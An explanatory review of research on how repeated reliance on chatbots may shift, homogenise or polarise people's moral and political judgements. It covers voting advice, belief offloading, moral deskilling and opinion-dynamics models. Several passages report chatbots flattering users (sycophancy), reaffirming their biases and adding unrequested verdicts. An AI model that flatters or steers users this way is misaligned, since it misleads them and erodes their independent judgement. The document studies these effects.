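# Long-run effects of language models on moral and political judgement

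## What a lasting influence on judgement would mean

A language model (LLM) is a system that developers train on large amounts of text to write answers to what a user types. A chatbot is a language model that a company offers for conversation. Since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, people have taken to chatbots many of the questions they used to take to friends, relatives and newspapers, including some moral and political ones, such as who is in the right, whom to believe and how to vote. Researchers who work on the long-run effects of language models study whether getting such answers repeatedly changes how people judge, and what happens when very many people get them from the same few systems.

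Before a 2026 primary, a Los Angeles voter named Mia Taylor photographed her ballot and asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, whom to vote for. Claude first refused, because Anthropic trains it to avoid political questions that could expose biases. Taylor, a liberal Democrat, then asked for links to progressive groups and for strategic options. Claude recommended that she vote for the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass, over her rival Nithya Raman, to stop the Republican candidate. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026) reports several such cases, including a libertarian in Atlanta who asked ChatGPT which candidate was the most libertarian, and a Californian who faced 61 candidates for governor and filled in his whole ballot in under half an hour.

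Family quarrels work the same way. Suppose that thousands of people have a brother who never repaid a loan and now wants another. Instead of each asking their own aunt for advice, they type nearly the same question into one of a handful of chatbots. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 44% of adults in the United States use ChatGPT and about a quarter use Google's Gemini. A model that is soft on debtors affects everyone who asks it, while an aunt with the same leaning affects only her own family.

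### Adviser, editor, explainer

LLM-mediated influence is influence on a person's judgement that passes through a language model, and it can take three routes. In one, the model serves as an adviser, as when Taylor asked it what to do and got an answer.

A model can also edit what a person writes. The lender in the example might draft an angry message to her brother and ask a chatbot to make it calmer. The calmer version may drop the accusation along with the anger. Her brother would then answer something she did not quite mean, and she may come to hold the milder view herself after sending it. In a 2025 poll reported by Florida Politics, about one-third of American adults said they used AI to help write emails, though few of those emails can have contained a moral argument.

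People also use language models to explain what others wrote or said. David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI persuasion, uploaded an hour-long video of a school board forum and asked which candidate best matched his values. People who get news from chatbots often ask for a summary, a simpler explanation or a judgement of the source, according to NewscastStudio's *Reuters Institute releases 2026 Digital News Report* (2026). A model's influence is harder to notice when it explains than when it advises, because the reader may never see the original. The influence also depends on what the model can find. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia, told the New York Times, in an article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that current tools probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media. Campaign strategists have begun publishing more material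 in the formats that chatbots are more likely to use, in the hope of better results.

A lasting influence need not be harmful. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly assigned California voters to use either a chatbot with access to the official guide to the November 2024 ballot initiatives or an ordinary digital guide. Those with the chatbot were better at answering in-depth questions. If such a voter permanently changes her mind about a measure because the chatbot helped her understand it, that is also a lasting influence on her judgement.

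### How many people ask

Gottfried and colleagues surveyed 5,119 people in February 2026 and found that about half of American adults use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily. Much smaller shares use them for the purposes that matter here: 13% get news from them and 10% turn to them for emotional support. The University of Oxford reported that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year across 48 countries and territories, based on its Reuters Institute's survey of almost 100,000 people.

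No survey has directly measured how many people take moral questions to a chatbot. The nearest is a May 2026 poll by Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, in which 27% of American adults online used chatbots for social or emotional purposes. This category is broad, because Elon University (2026), which ran the poll, counted people who chat for amusement along with those who want relationship advice. *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*, also from Elon University, gives a breakdown of the 27%. Among them, 53% agreed that they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, 31% had used it on major family issues, 26% to explore spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs, and 11% to explore how to vote. As a share of all online adults, that is about 14% for advice on other people and 3% for voting. The 3% is a minimum,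 because it leaves out people who ask chatbots about elections but don't use them for social or emotional purposes.

Chat logs give a similar order of magnitude. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that people ask what they should do in their own lives in roughly 6% of conversations, and that 12% of those conversations concern relationships. Anthropic counted questions like "should I lend to my brother?" but left out those that seek a general opinion, such as "is it wrong to refuse family?"

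Estimates of how many people use chatbots for political information depend heavily on the wording of the question. In a poll of registered voters reported in caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 56% of adults said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44% do at least occasionally. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that 11% get information about the government from a chatbot every day, up from 6% in 2024, but only 4% go to one first to check a story about the midterms. People can also encounter a model's account of politics without opening a chatbot. Six in ten adults read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, and in the poll caucusai reported, 62% of voters expected to use Google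 Search to learn about candidates. The explainer route probably reaches more people than the adviser route.

### Three claims that can come apart

Warnings about chatbots and public opinion tend to conflate three claims. The first is that a person's change of mind lasts. The second is that many people's changes make opinions across the population converge. The third is that the changed opinions feed back into the models, which then pass them on. Each claim can be true even if the others are false. The next section covers the reasons for expecting each of them.

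A change in people's judgement can last without bringing their views closer together or changing the model. For example, two sisters on opposite sides of a quarrel might each consult a chatbot and come away more certain that she is right, because models tend to agree with or flatter their users (a tendency known as sycophancy). If both are still more certain a year later, the change has lasted, but the sisters are further apart than before. If the company never trains on their conversations, those conversations don't change the model either. Rand sees a similar risk in election advice, where he says the tools tend to reaffirm voters' existing biases.

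Opinions can converge without lasting change in any individual. If a hundred thousand voters read much the same summary in the week before a referendum, their opinions could move closer together and then drift back within a month. They would already have voted, so even temporary convergence can have permanent consequences. Convergence can also persist when the influence of each answer fades, provided that people keep asking a model. If an answer's influence wears off in a week but people ask every day, their opinions stay close together for as long as the habit continues.

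Feedback between models and people can occur without lasting change or convergence in people's views. A chatbot may persuade someone for an afternoon, during which she posts her new view online, and a later model may learn from the post after she has changed her mind back. If separate communities use separate models, and each model learns only from its own community, feedback can occur in all of them without making the communities more alike.

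In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues tested how much people and chatbots change each other's positions. The experiment covered 266 people and 50 controversial topics. The researchers assigned each person to read a fixed statement against their view, debate a standard chatbot, or debate a chatbot that had their personal details. The chatbots argued against the participant for at least ten minutes. Participants' opinions barely moved, but the chatbots' stated positions moved a good deal towards the participants', and more so when the chatbots had personal details. Nobody retrained the model, however, so its new position lasted only for that conversation. In a full feedback loop, a model learns from people's opinions, influences those opinions, and then learns from the result.

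### Five opinions

The basic terms are easiest to tell apart with a numerical example. Suppose five people rate how far they agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), that one should go on lending to a brother who does not repay. Their ratings are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so the mean is 0.5. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, which is about 0.28 here. The table illustrates each term with a different change to these five ratings.

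| | Five opinions | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Shift | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Convergence | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Polarisation | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Persistence (a month after the shift) | 0.14, 0.34, 0.54, 0.74, 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Lock-in (before and after contrary evidence) | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

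A shift is a change in the average opinion. In the table's example of a shift, everyone moves up by 0.1, so people disagree as much as they did before. Convergence is a fall in the spread of opinions, whatever opinion the group settles on. In its example of convergence, each person moves halfway to the middle and the average stays the same, so a study that measured only averages would not detect the change.

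Opinions polarise when they gather into groups that are far apart. This usually raises the standard deviation, but not always. If three people had gathered at 0.3 and two at 0.8, the standard deviation would have fallen slightly, to 0.24. A researcher who looked only at that figure would report convergence and miss the two groups, which are half the scale apart.

Persistence is the share of an initial change that remains when researchers measure people again. The average rose by 0.10 after the conversation and was still 0.04 above its starting point a month later, so persistence is 40%. (In a real study, researchers would subtract any change in people who had no conversation.) This figure doesn't show how persistence differs between people. It would also be 40% if two people kept the whole change and the other three lost all of it.

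Lock-in is a state in which a belief or value has become dominant and new evidence no longer dislodges it. No single row of numbers can show this, because five people near 0.9 may simply have good reasons. Testing for it requires presenting evidence that would have moved the original five, such as proof that the brother gambles the money away, and seeing whether opinions change. High persistence after a month in which nothing challenged the belief is therefore weak evidence of lock-in.

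### Reading an effect size

Experimenters often report a change in standard deviations. They divide the difference between two averages by the spread of individual answers and call the result d. For the shift in the table, d is 0.1 divided by 0.28, or about 0.35.

Studies have found both larger and smaller effects. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people over repeated sessions with a chatbot. At the first session, people whose chatbot drew on a memory of them were less inclined to take its advice than the control group (d = −0.35). Over the sessions, people in all groups became more inclined to take the advice (d = 0.08). If answers follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.35 moves the average person from the middle of the original group to above 64% of it. A rise of 0.08, which would be too small to notice in a friend, moves them above 53%.

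Percentage points usually measure a change in the share of people who hold a view. If everyone above 0.5 counts as agreeing, two of the five agree before the shift and three agree afterwards, a rise of 20 percentage points. The same change is therefore a tenth of the scale, 0.35 standard deviations and 20 percentage points. (Some researchers also use "points" for steps on a scale from 0 to 100, where the change would be 10 points.) If the five had started as close together as in the convergence row, the same movement of 0.1 would have been 0.71 standard deviations, so a large effect size can mean either that people moved far or that their views were similar to begin with.

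Neither unit measures how much an effect matters to a society, which depends on how many people the effect reaches. If 15% of voters consult a chatbot and the chatbot moves 2% of those voters to one side, that side's overall share rises by 0.3 percentage points, enough to change the result of only a few elections.

### What each kind of study can establish

Argument can show how an effect might come about and what would have to be true for it to happen. Mathematical models show which outcomes follow from given rules of influence, but not whether people follow those rules. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares controlled trials, field studies and simulations. In a controlled trial, researchers randomly assign people to different chatbots, or to none, so they can attribute differences between the groups to the chatbot. However, people who know researchers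 are logging them may behave unnaturally. Field studies observe ordinary use by large and varied groups but cannot separate the chatbot's effect from other influences. In simulations, language models play the users, so researchers can explore long periods and harmful scenarios at no risk to anyone. But simulations drift into unrealistic behaviour over long stretches, can reproduce stereotypes, and cannot reveal a risk that is absent from the models' training data.

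The question seems to call for a trial that lasts for years, and none of these is one. The trials Mitchell and colleagues describe ran for three to twelve weeks. In one well-funded example, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,400 American adults either held twelve conversations about personal problems over three weeks or, in a control group, held none. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) includes a follow-up survey four weeks after the study ended. A field experiment on political opinion, discussed in a later section, ran for eight weeks.

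Long studies are difficult partly because participants drop out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. About a year later, only 439 of them (37%) answered a follow-up, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots altogether. The people who remain after a year may differ from those who left in ways that affect the results. It is also hard to find a control group that will avoid chatbots for two years when half the population already uses them. Companies replace their models every few months, so a long trial would end with results about a product that nobody uses any more.

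The companies have records that could help fill the gap, but outsiders can see little of them. In 2026 Anthropic let research groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR ask questions about samples of about 250,000 conversations each. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the groups received only totals and summaries, and each study used a new random sample, so nobody could follow the same user from one month to the next. Anthropic also acknowledges that transcripts alone cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom the person would have asked instead.

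## Why repeated reliance might change judgement, and why it might not

Because no trials have lasted for years, expectations still rest largely on arguments from psychology and philosophy. Each argument depends on a series of steps and could fail at a particular one, and researchers can specify in advance what evidence would show that it fails.

### Reasons to expect lasting change

Someone who saves her passwords on a computer no longer has to remember them. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading. In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) argue that people can hand over forming beliefs in much the same way, which they call belief offloading. In one example, a user asks a chatbot how to raise a problem with a romantic partner. The chatbot suggests some wording, but it also agrees that the partner was inconsiderate. Largely because of how the chatbot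 described the situation, the user comes to think that the partner does not respect them (uptake). The user acts on this belief by starting an argument (formation), and the belief goes on shaping their decisions about the relationship (integration). Other beliefs about the partner may then change to fit.

Guingrich and colleagues contrast this with delegation, in which a person asks for the arguments for and against a policy and then decides for herself. The two are hard for an observer to tell apart because both can lead to the same opinion. The difference is whether she holds that opinion mainly because the model endorsed it.

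A fully offloaded belief lasts by definition, because integration is one of the three conditions, but this does not show that such beliefs are common. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, describes users who repeatedly asked a chatbot's permission for choices about spending, dating and careers, accepted its verdicts with replies such as "you're right", and adopted its moral vocabulary. This looks like uptake, but the transcripts end too early to show integration. If researchers found that such users had returned to their own standards a month later, the argument would be much weaker.

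Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, described a slower process that she called moral deskilling. In *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai explain how it works. Judging a situation well takes skill, because a person has to notice what matters and work out how her principles apply. People keep that skill by practising it. When a model gives them finished verdicts, they practise less and gradually get worse at judging without it, much as people who always follow GPS directions get worse at finding their way. In an example from the University of Cape Town's *From Transcendence to Dependence* (2025), someone who writes her own reply in a quarrel has to decide whether to retaliate, offer peace or demand justice. If a chatbot writes the reply, she may never make that decision.

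People routinely lose skills to machines, often without regret. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains why language models may be different. A calculator weakens one narrow skill and is almost always right, while a language model may weaken reasoning, writing and judgement together without being reliable at each one.

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai expect people who lose access to their adviser to return to their earlier moral state, because they never understood the advice. They also warn that these people could end up less competent than before they had an adviser. Only this second outcome would be evidence of deskilling, since a return to the earlier state would mean that the advice had no lasting effect. To test for deskilling, researchers would have to take the model away from heavy users, give them new dilemmas, and compare their answers with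 their own earlier ones and with those of non-users. Little evidence of any kind exists so far. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that conceptual and narrative reviews dominate the literature on moral deskilling. The deskilling argument also holds only if asking a chatbot replaces thinking. Someone who would otherwise have sent an angry message at once loses no practice by stopping to ask a chatbot.

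People discount advice from anyone who stands to gain by it. Someone deciding whether to lend money to a brother, for example, may discount the advice of an aunt to whom the brother also owes money. A chatbot has no visible stake in the loan. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports that theorists often picture artificial advisers as emotionally detached and free of personal prejudice. If users share that picture, they may examine a chatbot's advice less closely and have less reason to reconsider it later. Mild evidence against this comes from *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, in which Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) found that the same advice on everyday dilemmas was equally persuasive whether it was attributed to ChatGPT or to a human philosopher. But the philosopher had nothing to gain either, so a fairer test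 would compare the chatbot with an adviser who did.

The argument from a common source is about populations. When people get advice from many different relatives and friends, the advisers' leanings partly cancel out, but a leaning shared by a few widely used models does not. Schools, books and search engines also spread uniform ideas, but Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, think that language models differ in an important way. They think a reader has to absorb a book's ideas and adapts them as she applies them to her own problem, whereas a model applies them for her.

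This argument depends on models differing from each other less than human advisers do, and early evidence suggests that this is the case. The Oxford Internet Institute reported in 2026 that several models, when editing social media posts on contested topics, tended to push them in similar directions, even when instructed to preserve the meaning. The argument also depends on each model giving different people broadly similar answers, which sycophancy might prevent.

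A sycophantic model could harden users' opinions. A lender might describe a quarrel from her own side, become more certain when the chatbot agrees with her, and then ask a more slanted question. Guingrich and colleagues add that people tend to seek out information that confirms what they believe, and that a model with a memory of past conversations is more likely to give answers that fit those beliefs. Her certainty could therefore grow without any new evidence. This would not happen if users recognised the agreement as flattery and discounted it, which experiments on sycophantic advice can test.

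### Reasons to expect little

Moral opinions may be harder to change than other opinions. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) review psychological research suggesting that emotions and quick intuitions drive most moral judgements, and that people often come up with their reasons afterwards. If this is right, a chatbot that supplies new reasons may not change the underlying reaction. The lender may agree that she owes her brother nothing and still feel guilty when he rings. Guingrich and colleagues themselves ask whether people can offload moral commitments or beliefs that define who they are.

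However, the same review contains evidence for the other side. Moral principles that people apply often enough can become automatic and then work like intuitions. A view that someone rehearses with a chatbot every week for two years might eventually feel like her own gut reaction. If heavy users' snap judgements of new cases moved towards the model's, that would count against the argument from emotion.

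People also say that they do not want moral advice from machines. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) reports an experiment with 642 people that used dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column. Of those who saw only the dilemmas, 72.6% preferred to get advice from a human expert. Of those who also read labelled advice from the columnist and GPT-4, 53.2% preferred the columnist's. Without labels, 46.3% did. The drop from 72.6% to 53.2% may come partly from the wording, because the researchers asked the first group whom they would rather consult and the others which advice was more useful. Even so, this distrust looks fairly easy to reduce.

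Distrusting a machine may also protect people from its influence less than they think. A participant in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, wrote "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and none of those advised by the robot described following it blindly. But such statements are a poor guide to how much advice influences people. In the experiment by Landes, Francis and Everett, people rated the human adviser as more trustworthy than the machine but moved just as far towards the machine's advice as towards the human's. Distrust probably protects people mainly by keeping them from asking a machine for advice.

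People choose whether to ask chatbots about moral and political questions, which is another reason to expect small effects. In an experiment, the researcher chooses the topic and the participant has to read the answer, whereas in ordinary use most people mostly ask about other things. Ben Tappin and colleagues, whose work on political persuasion LSE (the London School of Economics) reported, note that chatbots persuade best when people engage at length with arguments full of information, and that this may be hard to achieve in ordinary life. However, the user in the romantic partner example asked only for help with wording and got a verdict as well. If chatbots often add opinions that users didn't ask for, people's choice of questions limits the effects less than it seems to.

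People who use chatbots still argue with their families and read the news, and losing a job or a war may change their politics more than any conversation with a chatbot. *AI Moral Enhancement*, a reply to Giubilini and Savulescu, argues that people improve morally by talking to each other, with information technology connecting them, and objects to treating AI as a self-contained oracle. This suggests that other influences will often outweigh a model's. But a model's influence could also spread through other people, since a relative asked for a second opinion may have consulted the same chatbot. Guingrich and colleagues point out that people can pick up beliefs from acquaintances who rely heavily on AI, so a minority of users might affect a whole network.

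Finally, opinions may return to what they were. Landes, Francis and Everett think the changes they observed may be fairly short-lived, because advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, so people seemed to respond to the recommendation alone. They contrast this with an experiment on conspiracy theories by Costello and colleagues, in which conversations with ChatGPT reduced belief by 20% on average and the reduction had not significantly changed two months later. Conspiracy theories are matters of fact, though, and a person who learns a fact can remember it after the conversation.

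Even if the effect of each conversation fades, repeated conversations can add up to a larger change. Suppose that each conversation moves an opinion by 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100, always in the same direction. If half of the accumulated change survives until the next conversation, the total never exceeds 4 points. If 90% survives, the total approaches 20. This calculation assumes that the fiftieth conversation is as persuasive as the first, which seems unlikely, but it illustrates why a trial with a single conversation cannot establish or rule out a large long-run effect.

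### Two predictions that pull apart

If these effects do last, there are conflicting arguments about what they will do to a population. A common source should draw people towards the same opinions. Sycophancy should entrench the opinions each person already has, and polarise people who started on opposite sides. Personalisation works against convergence even without flattery, because a model that remembers one user's religion and another's atheism may advise them differently. Guingrich and colleagues expect both homogenisation and entrenchment, and they call the size and direction of the effects empirical questions.

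Both forces can act in the same conversation. Suppose a chatbot talks to the five people who rated lending to the brother at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. It pulls each of them a fifth of the way towards its own position of 0.6. It also flatters them, which pushes each person further from the middle of the scale by a tenth of their distance from it. The standard deviation falls from 0.28 to 0.25, so their opinions converge. If the flattery pushes them by three-tenths instead, the standard deviation rises to 0.31 and their opinions spread out. In this example, opinions converge whenever the pull is stronger than the push. The average rises from 0.50 to 0.52 in both cases, so it doesn't show whether opinions have converged.

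In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews expects chatbots, on balance, to pull users toward similar views. He argues that social media companies select different material for each user, while a chatbot behaves much the same for everyone until a user gives it context, and few people give it much. His main doubt is sycophancy, though he suspects that it affects only a minority of users, after very long exchanges. Chatbots with memory weaken his case somewhat, since they gather context without any effort from the user.

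Chatbots could bring people closer together on public facts and drive them further apart in private quarrels. When someone asks what a ballot measure would do, the model can draw on public documents that are the same for everybody, but when a woman asks whether her brother has treated her badly, it has only her account. Chatbots could also make people's reasons more alike while their conclusions diverge. Two quarrelling sisters, for example, might each blame the other in the same phrases about boundaries and respect.

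### Would convergence be bad?

Sourati and colleagues base their case for diversity partly on John Stuart Mill, who wrote in *On Liberty* that nobody can come close to full knowledge of a subject without listening to "persons of every variety of opinion". They also argue that when many people estimate something independently, their errors tend to cancel. If 100 people each guess with a typical error of 10, in random directions, the typical error of their average is about 1. If they all copy a model whose typical error is 2, each person's typical error falls from 10 to 2, but the group average's rises from about 1 to 2, because everyone is wrong in the same way.

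That arithmetic applies to questions with a right answer, such as how likely the brother is to repay. It is less useful for deciding what a sister owes a brother, because nobody can measure the error. Mill's argument covers such questions too, but it concerns what people hear, and a chatbot could present more opinions than the lender would hear from her family. Mill also thought that people should hear arguments from those who actually believe them, and language models do badly by that standard. In an example from Sourati and colleagues, a model was supposed to give the views on immigration of a person with impaired vision, and its answer began with regret that it could not "visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border".

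Sourati and colleagues also argue that opinions would not converge on a neutral middle, because training data overrepresent English-speaking, wealthy and educated people. According to USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing*, models tend to favour individual freedom and fairness over tradition, authority and community, which matter more in many non-Western cultures. If everyone converged on the models' priorities, some people's views would have to change much more than others'. Sourati and colleagues do concede that diversity has drawbacks, since people who think very differently find it harder to communicate and coordinate.

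Writers who welcome convergence point to the errors and hostility in people's current opinions. In January 2026, an immigration agent in Minneapolis shot and killed a driver, Renee Good, and people on X asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, whether she had tried to run the agent over. Grok answered that she had not, which annoyed many conservatives who had come to the thread through Musk. Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers. He takes this as a sign that chatbots can settle some factual disputes even for people who do not want to hear the answer.

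In an article excerpted by The Living Library, John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times found a similar tendency in conversations about policy and society. All the chatbots he examined nudged people from extreme positions towards more moderate views closer to those of experts, even after he allowed for sycophancy. Grok led people towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek led them towards the centre-left. So if conservatives chose Grok and liberals chose GPT, both groups might become more moderate but never come to share the same views.

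Moderate opinions can be wrong, and expert opinion is not neutral about who should have power. The philosopher Dan Williams, whose essay Hvylya summarises, argues that social media helped populists by exposing voters to views from outside the elite and making it easier to organise around them, and that language models have the opposite effect. Matthews quotes him as saying that social media "democratised information" and language models "technocratise it". People who think experts are mostly right will welcome this more than people who think experts ignore people like them.

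Chatbots might also lower hostility without changing anyone's position. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, hypothesised that people who have a pleasant conversation with an AI that disagrees with them may become less polarised towards other people. Much of Mill's worry would then not apply, because people could go on disagreeing.

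Matthews uses American television news as a precedent for convergence. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the television sets in use at dinner time were tuned to one of three network newscasts. Americans shared a picture of the world, but it was slanted. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation in the South. A few years later, Smith could say the same things without trouble, because the country and the newsrooms had changed. The consensus was narrow, but it could change. Whether a consensus mediated by language models could change as easily depends partly on how the models learn from their users.

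Giubilini and Savulescu propose an artificial moral adviser that would correct errors without giving everyone the same values. They argue that people often fail by their own standards. For example, someone who cares about the environment may throw a cup into the wrong bin because she doesn't know what it is made of. The adviser would ask her what she values, gather the relevant facts, and tell her which option best fits her principles. They model it on philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", who is fully informed, disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, it would not apply one standard to everyone. The opinions of a Catholic and a utilitarian would converge on the facts but not on values, so the two could get different advice, within basic limits such as a ban on advising people to kill or steal.

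Unlike a flatterer, an adviser that works from the user's own values would sometimes give unwelcome answers. It might tell someone who says she is a strict utilitarian to give away most of her income. She would then have to do so, settle for a milder form of utilitarianism, or admit that she isn't a utilitarian. Giubilini and Savulescu count this as a benefit, because it makes people compare their principles with their intuitions and adjust one or the other.

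It is doubtful that people would use the adviser in this way. Landes, Francis and Everett found that people tend to accept a recommendation that seems good enough and reject it only if the reasons are plainly absurd, which involves little weighing of principles. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai therefore propose an adviser that questions its users, as Socrates did, and leaves the conclusion to them. Such an adviser would give people practice in judging and would be less likely to lead them all to the same answer. But it would have to compete with chatbots that simply answer, and a voter choosing among 61 candidates for governor may prefer one of those.

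## Mathematical models in which the AI's own opinion stays fixed

An LLM may make its users' opinions more alike by being a common source, or less alike by flattering them. People also talk to each other, so a small change in one person's opinion can spread. Opinion dynamics uses equations or simulations to study how people in a group change each other's opinions. A researcher chooses a rule for how each person revises her opinion after hearing other people's, applies it repeatedly, and works out where the opinions settle. The mathematical models described here add an LLM whose opinion or bias never changes. This leaves out any feedback from users to the LLM, but it keeps the mathematics simple enough to see which assumptions produce which results.

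### Three rules of influence

Under the simplest rule, which Morris DeGroot published in 1974, people repeatedly average their opinions with those of the people they listen to:

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here xⱼ(t) is person j's opinion in round t, and Wᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to it. Each person's weights add up to 1. If the five people who rated lending to the brother at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 each give half the weight to their own current opinion and half to the group's average, the standard deviation of their opinions halves from 0.28 to 0.14 after one round. It halves again in every later round, so the five opinions converge on 0.5. According to Noorazar's *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics* (2020), a group that follows this rule reaches consensus if and only if, after some number of rounds, at least one person's opinion has reached everybody.

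Real groups rarely agree completely. In 1990 Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen therefore added stubbornness, the weight a person keeps on her original opinion:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

The stubbornness λᵢ lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0.3 for all five people, their opinions settle at about 0.32, 0.41, 0.50, 0.59 and 0.68. They end up closer together (the standard deviation is now 0.13) but never agree, because each person is always pulled back toward her starting opinion. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites Friedkin and a colleague for the claim that no other rule has been tested in a consistent series of experiments with people. Friedkin is not a neutral judge of that, and those experiments concerned people influencing each other without an LLM in between.

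Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause proposed a model in 2002 in which people consider only opinions near their own. In each round, a person moves to the plain average of all opinions, including her own, that differ from hers by less than a threshold, ε. Suppose five people start at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. With a threshold of 0.15, none of them ever moves, because their opinions are at least 0.2 apart. With a threshold of 0.22, all five agree on 0.5 after six rounds. If three of them had started at 0.3 and two at 0.8, any threshold below 0.5 would have kept the two groups apart forever. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, describes the passage from many groups to one as irregular and non-monotonic, meaning that a slightly higher threshold can sometimes leave more disagreement.

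Even without an LLM, these rules differ in whether they lead people to converge, so a result about LLMs depends partly on the rule used.

### An LLM as one more voice

Li, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Impact of Large Language Models on Collective Opinion Dynamics*, added an LLM to the Hegselmann-Krause rule. They simulated groups of people with random opinions between −1 and 1. Non-users average their opinions with those of people whose opinions differ from their own by no more than their threshold. Partial users do the same but also include the LLM's opinion if it falls within the threshold. Full users adopt the LLM's opinion at once and ignore everyone else.

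They also made some people more influential than others and gave each person a random reluctance to change opinion. They call this reluctance stubbornness, but it is a weight on a person's current opinion rather than her original one, so it slows her change without pulling her back to where she started. They ran each of 7,986 combinations of threshold, LLM opinion and mix of users 100 times.

The final standard deviation averaged 0.267 in groups made up entirely of non-users, 0.370 (38.6% higher) in groups of partial users, and 0 in groups of full users. Li and colleagues conclude that sensible use of LLMs increases the diversity of opinion, while overreliance eliminates it.

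Full users agree after one round whatever the other settings are, but this is not really a finding, because Li and colleagues defined them as people who copy the LLM.

Li and colleagues suggest only that the result for partial users may come from people drawing on several sources, but their equations point to a more specific mechanism. Suppose there are two equal groups, at −0.4 and 0.4, and the threshold is 0.6. Without an LLM, the groups are too far apart to influence each other, and the standard deviation stays at 0.4. An LLM with a constant opinion of 0.9 is close enough to influence the upper group, which drifts to 0.9, but too far from the lower group, which stays at −0.4. The standard deviation rises to 0.65. An LLM with an extreme opinion can thus increase diversity by drawing nearby people away from everyone else, which is polarisation rather than a lively exchange of views.

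If the LLM's opinion is 0 instead, it is close enough to both groups to influence them, so both drift towards it and end up in full agreement. In Li and colleagues' simulations of a mixed population, the spread of opinions was likewise smallest when the LLM's opinion was 0, the average of the starting opinions, and grew as the LLM's opinion moved towards either extreme.

The 38.6% is an average over eleven LLM opinions, evenly spaced from −1 to 1, so an LLM at either extreme counts as much as one in the middle. Companies do not space their products' opinions evenly across this range. If chatbots nudge people towards moderate views, as John Burn-Murdoch found, the relevant settings are those near the middle, where the same rule gives less diversity. The figure is therefore weak evidence that partial reliance would make real opinions more varied.

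Li and colleagues also recommend a ratio of roughly four non-users to twelve partial users to one full user for the most diversity. This ratio comes from the settings that left the most separate groups, all of which had a threshold of 0. People with that threshold ignore everyone who differs from them at all, including an LLM, so it hardly matters how many of them are partial users. The simulations do support the simpler claim that the average opinion moves towards the LLM's. When the LLM's opinion was −1, adding a few people with fixed opposite, neutral or random opinions reduced this shift.

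### What happens to a post when an LLM improves it

A chatbot that people consult is a bit like another acquaintance, whereas an LLM that edits their posts changes what everyone else appears to think. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, measured how much LLMs alter posts and then modelled the consequences mathematically.

Researchers gave nine LLMs from five families (Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen) short texts written by people on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control, nuclear energy and school uniforms. They asked the LLMs to turn an argument into a social media post or improve an existing post, while keeping the user's voice and meaning. Each LLM edited each text fifteen times, five for each of three wordings of the request.

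Tsirtsis and colleagues built classifiers that score a text from 0 (against the topic) to 1 (in favour) by comparing it with typical examples of each side. The classifiers put 87% of the original posts and 90% of the original arguments on the correct side. The bias of an edit is the edited text's score minus the original's. An LLM that only made every post more forceful would raise supporters' scores and lower opponents', and on a balanced set of posts these changes would roughly cancel. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore looked for a directional bias, a tendency to push texts on a topic towards one side.

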